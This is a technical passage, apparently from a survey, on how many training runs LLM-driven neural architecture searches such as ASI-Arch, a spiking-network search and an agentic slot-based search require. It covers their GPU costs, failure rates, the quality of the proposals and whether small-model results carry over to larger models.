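The finalists also trained 18% to 32% slower than DeltaNet. All the networks trained on the same amount of text, but DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more in the time the finalists needed.

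Zhao and colleagues later retrained 97 of the ASI-Arch designs and 20 hand-designed networks on two small tasks. Plain DeltaNet did best of all 117. The ASI-Arch designs' advantage over DeltaNet evidently does not carry over to every setting, but this does not refute the original results, because Zhao and colleagues used different models and datasets.

### 22,000 proposals and 151 training runs

ASI-Arch trained nearly every design that passed its checks. Zhao and colleagues generated far more designs in their 2026 search for spiking networks, and trained only a small fraction of them. Each design had to train on two tasks: predicting text from WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and ListOps, in which a network works out the value of nested expressions. On a V100, the first took about 1 GPU-hour and the second about 20. For the 151 new architectures they trained, the total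 was

151 × (1 + 20) = 3,171 GPU-hours, or about 132 GPU-days.

This figure leaves out the full-scale training of the winners and the use of the language model, which cost about $170. It also leaves out the 20 hand-designed networks that the search started from, which would add 420 GPU-hours at the same rate.

The search ran for ten rounds. In each, the language model (Gemini-2.5-Flash) wrote programs until 1,080 had passed automatic checks. About 18% of the programs failed to run, 3% used information about future items, and 30% were nearly identical to earlier ones. The remaining 49% passed, so it took about 22,000 programs to get 10,800 accepted designs. The search trained one in every 146 programs it generated. Training all the accepted designs would have taken 226,800 GPU-hours, or 26 years on one GPU.

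To choose which designs to train, the program described each one with 21 numbers. Some described its structure, such as the number of weights, and others came from passing data through the untrained network, as zero-cost proxies do. A statistical model used the results of the networks trained so far to predict each new design's performance. The program then chose up to 16 designs per round that combined high predicted performance with novelty.

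This filtering improved the results slightly. In shorter searches on WikiText-2 alone, each repeated three times, the full method found a network with a perplexity of 56.2. When the language model sampled designs and the program trained some of them without using predictions, the best network reached 57.5.

### Programs that fail

Uzun, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) had a much higher failure rate in *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs*. They asked a language model with 7 billion weights to rewrite an image network with different layer widths, and collected 2,000 programs over eight rounds. Only 462 of these (23.1%) gave a valid result on CIFAR-100. Of the rest, 1,348 stopped with an error, 185 produced no output and 5 ran on the wrong dataset.

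Language models often fail to produce valid designs even when the task is less restrictive or the model is stronger. In a later test of ASI-Arch with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 37.4% of attempts produced a valid design. The rate was 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program for evolving code, with the same model.

How much failed programs add to the cost of a search depends on how soon they fail and how long valid ones train. If a share s of programs is valid, there are (1 − s)/s failures for each valid program, or 3.3 when s is 23.1%. If each failure occupied a GPU for one minute, failures would add 3.3 minutes per valid design. This would be negligible in the spiking search, where training takes 21 hours. In the study by Uzun and colleagues, valid networks trained for one epoch, with a median time of 35 seconds, so the failures would take several times as long as the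 training. The researchers estimate that failed programs used about two thirds of the running time. Training the 462 valid networks took 7.4 GPU-hours.

Other faulty programs run normally but copy the next word from their input instead of predicting it. Woehrle and colleagues had to exclude the same fault from their search. ASI-Arch and the spiking search both check for it. ASI-Arch does this by changing later words and testing whether the network's output for earlier words stays the same.

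### A language model that designs the search space

The agentic search of Jeong and colleagues gives the language model a more limited role. It has three phases:

1. The language model proposes complete networks and training settings, sees their results, and proposes more, for up to 160 networks. The best one becomes the starting design.
2. The language model turns the starting design into a program with slots. Some slots hold whole sections of the network, and others can add a small operation between sections. One slot changes the learning rate. The model writes up to eight alternatives for each slot, and a program checks that they all run.
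3. AmoebaNet-style evolution searches for the best combination, training up to 160 more networks.

The slots make the unlimited search space finite again. In an early experiment, Jeong and colleagues gave every operation its own slot, which produced as many as 10^90 combinations. They therefore let the language model design larger blocks that work as units, much as cell-based searches had done with hand-designed spaces.

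The starting design from the first phase beat the best published result on 10 of 17 tasks, and the complete method did so on 11. On CIFAR-100, the error fell from 16.74% after the first phase to 15.50% after the third, compared with 19.39% for an expert's design.

The contribution of the third phase is less certain, because those results come from one run per task. When the researchers repeated six tasks ten times each, evolution gave a significant improvement on three. On the other three, the average test result was slightly worse than the starting design's. On Spherical, where the network classifies images projected onto a sphere, the error fell from 45.1% to 38.7% in the main run, but the average over ten runs fell only from 47.4% to 45.2%.

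The 17 searches took about 4,600 GPU-hours, or 192 GPU-days, in total on RTX 2080 Ti cards. They covered around 4,500 networks, an average of about one GPU-hour each, including the longer training of the finalists. On CIFAR-100, the agentic search took 285 GPU-hours. A version of DARTS, which shares weights, took only 9.5 GPU-hours on a faster card, but the error of DARTS was 24.02%.

The one-hour limit on training may also have influenced the designs. Nearly 38% of the successful short runs used at least 95% of the hour, so networks that learn slowly were at a disadvantage, as in Argonne's searches on Theta.

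### Whether better proposals reduce the number of training runs

If a language model proposes good designs more often than random mutation, a search needs fewer training runs to find one. Jeong and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. On six tasks, they compared 160 proposals from a language model with 500 networks from an evolutionary search in einspace that started from a published network. The language model's best design was better on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin. On CIFARTile, a task with tiled photographs, its error was 11.2%, compared with 39.4% for the best network from the evolutionary search.

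The language model also chose the training settings, which explains part of the gap. When Jeong and colleagues retrained their final designs with einspace's settings, the designs still performed better on four of the six tasks.

Random search also did better in the language model's search space. It reached an error of 11.3% on CIFARTile with 160 networks from the slotted program, compared with 69.1% with 1,000 networks from einspace. In terms of the 3/p rule, good networks were much more common in the language model's space.

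A language model may not propose better networks as a search goes on. Uzun and colleagues retrained a language model on its successful designs before each new round, but the average accuracy of its networks barely changed over the eight rounds, from 21.2% to 21.6%. The most accurate network, at 36.8%, came from the seventh round, but the best of the eighth was less accurate than the best of the first.

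Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well language models choose experiments in AI research more generally. Their eight tasks include training small language models and selecting training data. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a second model, the same for everyone, writes the code. Each attempt may use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours. The main measure is

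compute multiplier = GPU time the human needs to reach a score ÷ GPU time the model needs to reach it.

The human result for each task is the best attempt from a group of 24 experts, with at least two experts per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed a little under half as much GPU time as the best human attempts. OpenAI's o1, a much older model, had a multiplier of 0.07. The choice of language model could therefore greatly affect how much training a search needs.

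If the figure of 2.3 held for architecture search, a search that needed 100 equally long training runs would need only 43. But TasteVal's tasks are not architecture searches, and the figure comes from a comparison with people, not with evolution or Bayesian optimisation. TasteVal's experiments also run one at a time and return quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two other Claude models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

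Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. The best model's error was about halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the minimum set by random variation in training. Even the strongest proposers therefore cannot predict results accurately enough to replace training.

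Most of the proposals recombine known ideas. Among 540 final submissions to TasteVal, the researchers found none with a component new to the literature. A language model that classified the sources of the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs traced about 52% to published papers, 38% to earlier experiments, and 10% to neither.

### From small test models to large ones

All these savings depend on results from small models predicting those from large ones. This can be checked for about 100 of Xu and colleagues' successful designs, which have results listed at both 20 million and 340 million weights. The ten designs with the highest benchmark scores at the small size beat Gated DeltaNet by an average of 1.35 percentage points at the larger size, and the ten with the lowest scores beat it by about 1.3. Among these designs, the small-size benchmark scores are therefore almost no help in predicting which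 will be better when enlarged.

Chance explains much of this. The small models answered 500 questions on each of seven benchmarks, which gives their average score a random error of about 0.8 points, and most designs scored within two points of each other. The list also leaves out the designs that did badly at 340 million weights, so it cannot show how well the small models separated good designs from bad ones. Training loss was a better guide. The ten designs with the lowest loss at the small size improved on Gated DeltaNet's loss by 0.051 at the larger size, and the ten with the highest loss improved on it by 0.029.

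In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tested fewer but larger networks than ASI-Arch did. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems, and let them propose designs in turn. Over 80 rounds, the team trained and tested 63 networks with 150 million weights each. Each network received about as much training compute as a standard network trained on 15 billion tokens, or roughly 110 times as much as a candidate in ASI-Arch. The search therefore used about four times as much computation as ASI-Arch's exploration stage, although it trained only about 1/28 as many networks.

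The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, the hand-designed network that the search started from. Liu and colleagues trained both networks at two sizes, with equal training compute. Lower perplexity is better.

| | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million | Winner, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | Winner, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
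| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding facts in artificial texts | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

The winner was still ahead at the larger size, but its lead in finding facts shrank from 4 points to 0.4, while a small deficit on common-sense questions became a lead of nearly 2 points. Even at the small size, the quick test used during the search had overestimated its ability to find facts, giving 50.0% rather than 28.9%.

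In the spiking search, a network called LoopMem had a perplexity of 60.5 on WikiText-2, worse than the 58.3 of the best hand-designed spiking network. A search that selected only for low perplexity on WikiText-2 would have discarded LoopMem, but the researchers kept it because it was unusual and reasonably good on both tasks. After full training on WikiText-103, which has about 50 times as much text, LoopMem did better, with a perplexity of 27.8 compared with 34.5 for the hand-designed network.

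Checking a design at a larger size can take as much computation as finding it. By the weights-times-tokens rule, training Liu and colleagues' winning design once with 1.3 billion weights took about as much as training all 63 small candidates. The larger model still has only about a ninetieth as many weights as gpt-oss-120b.
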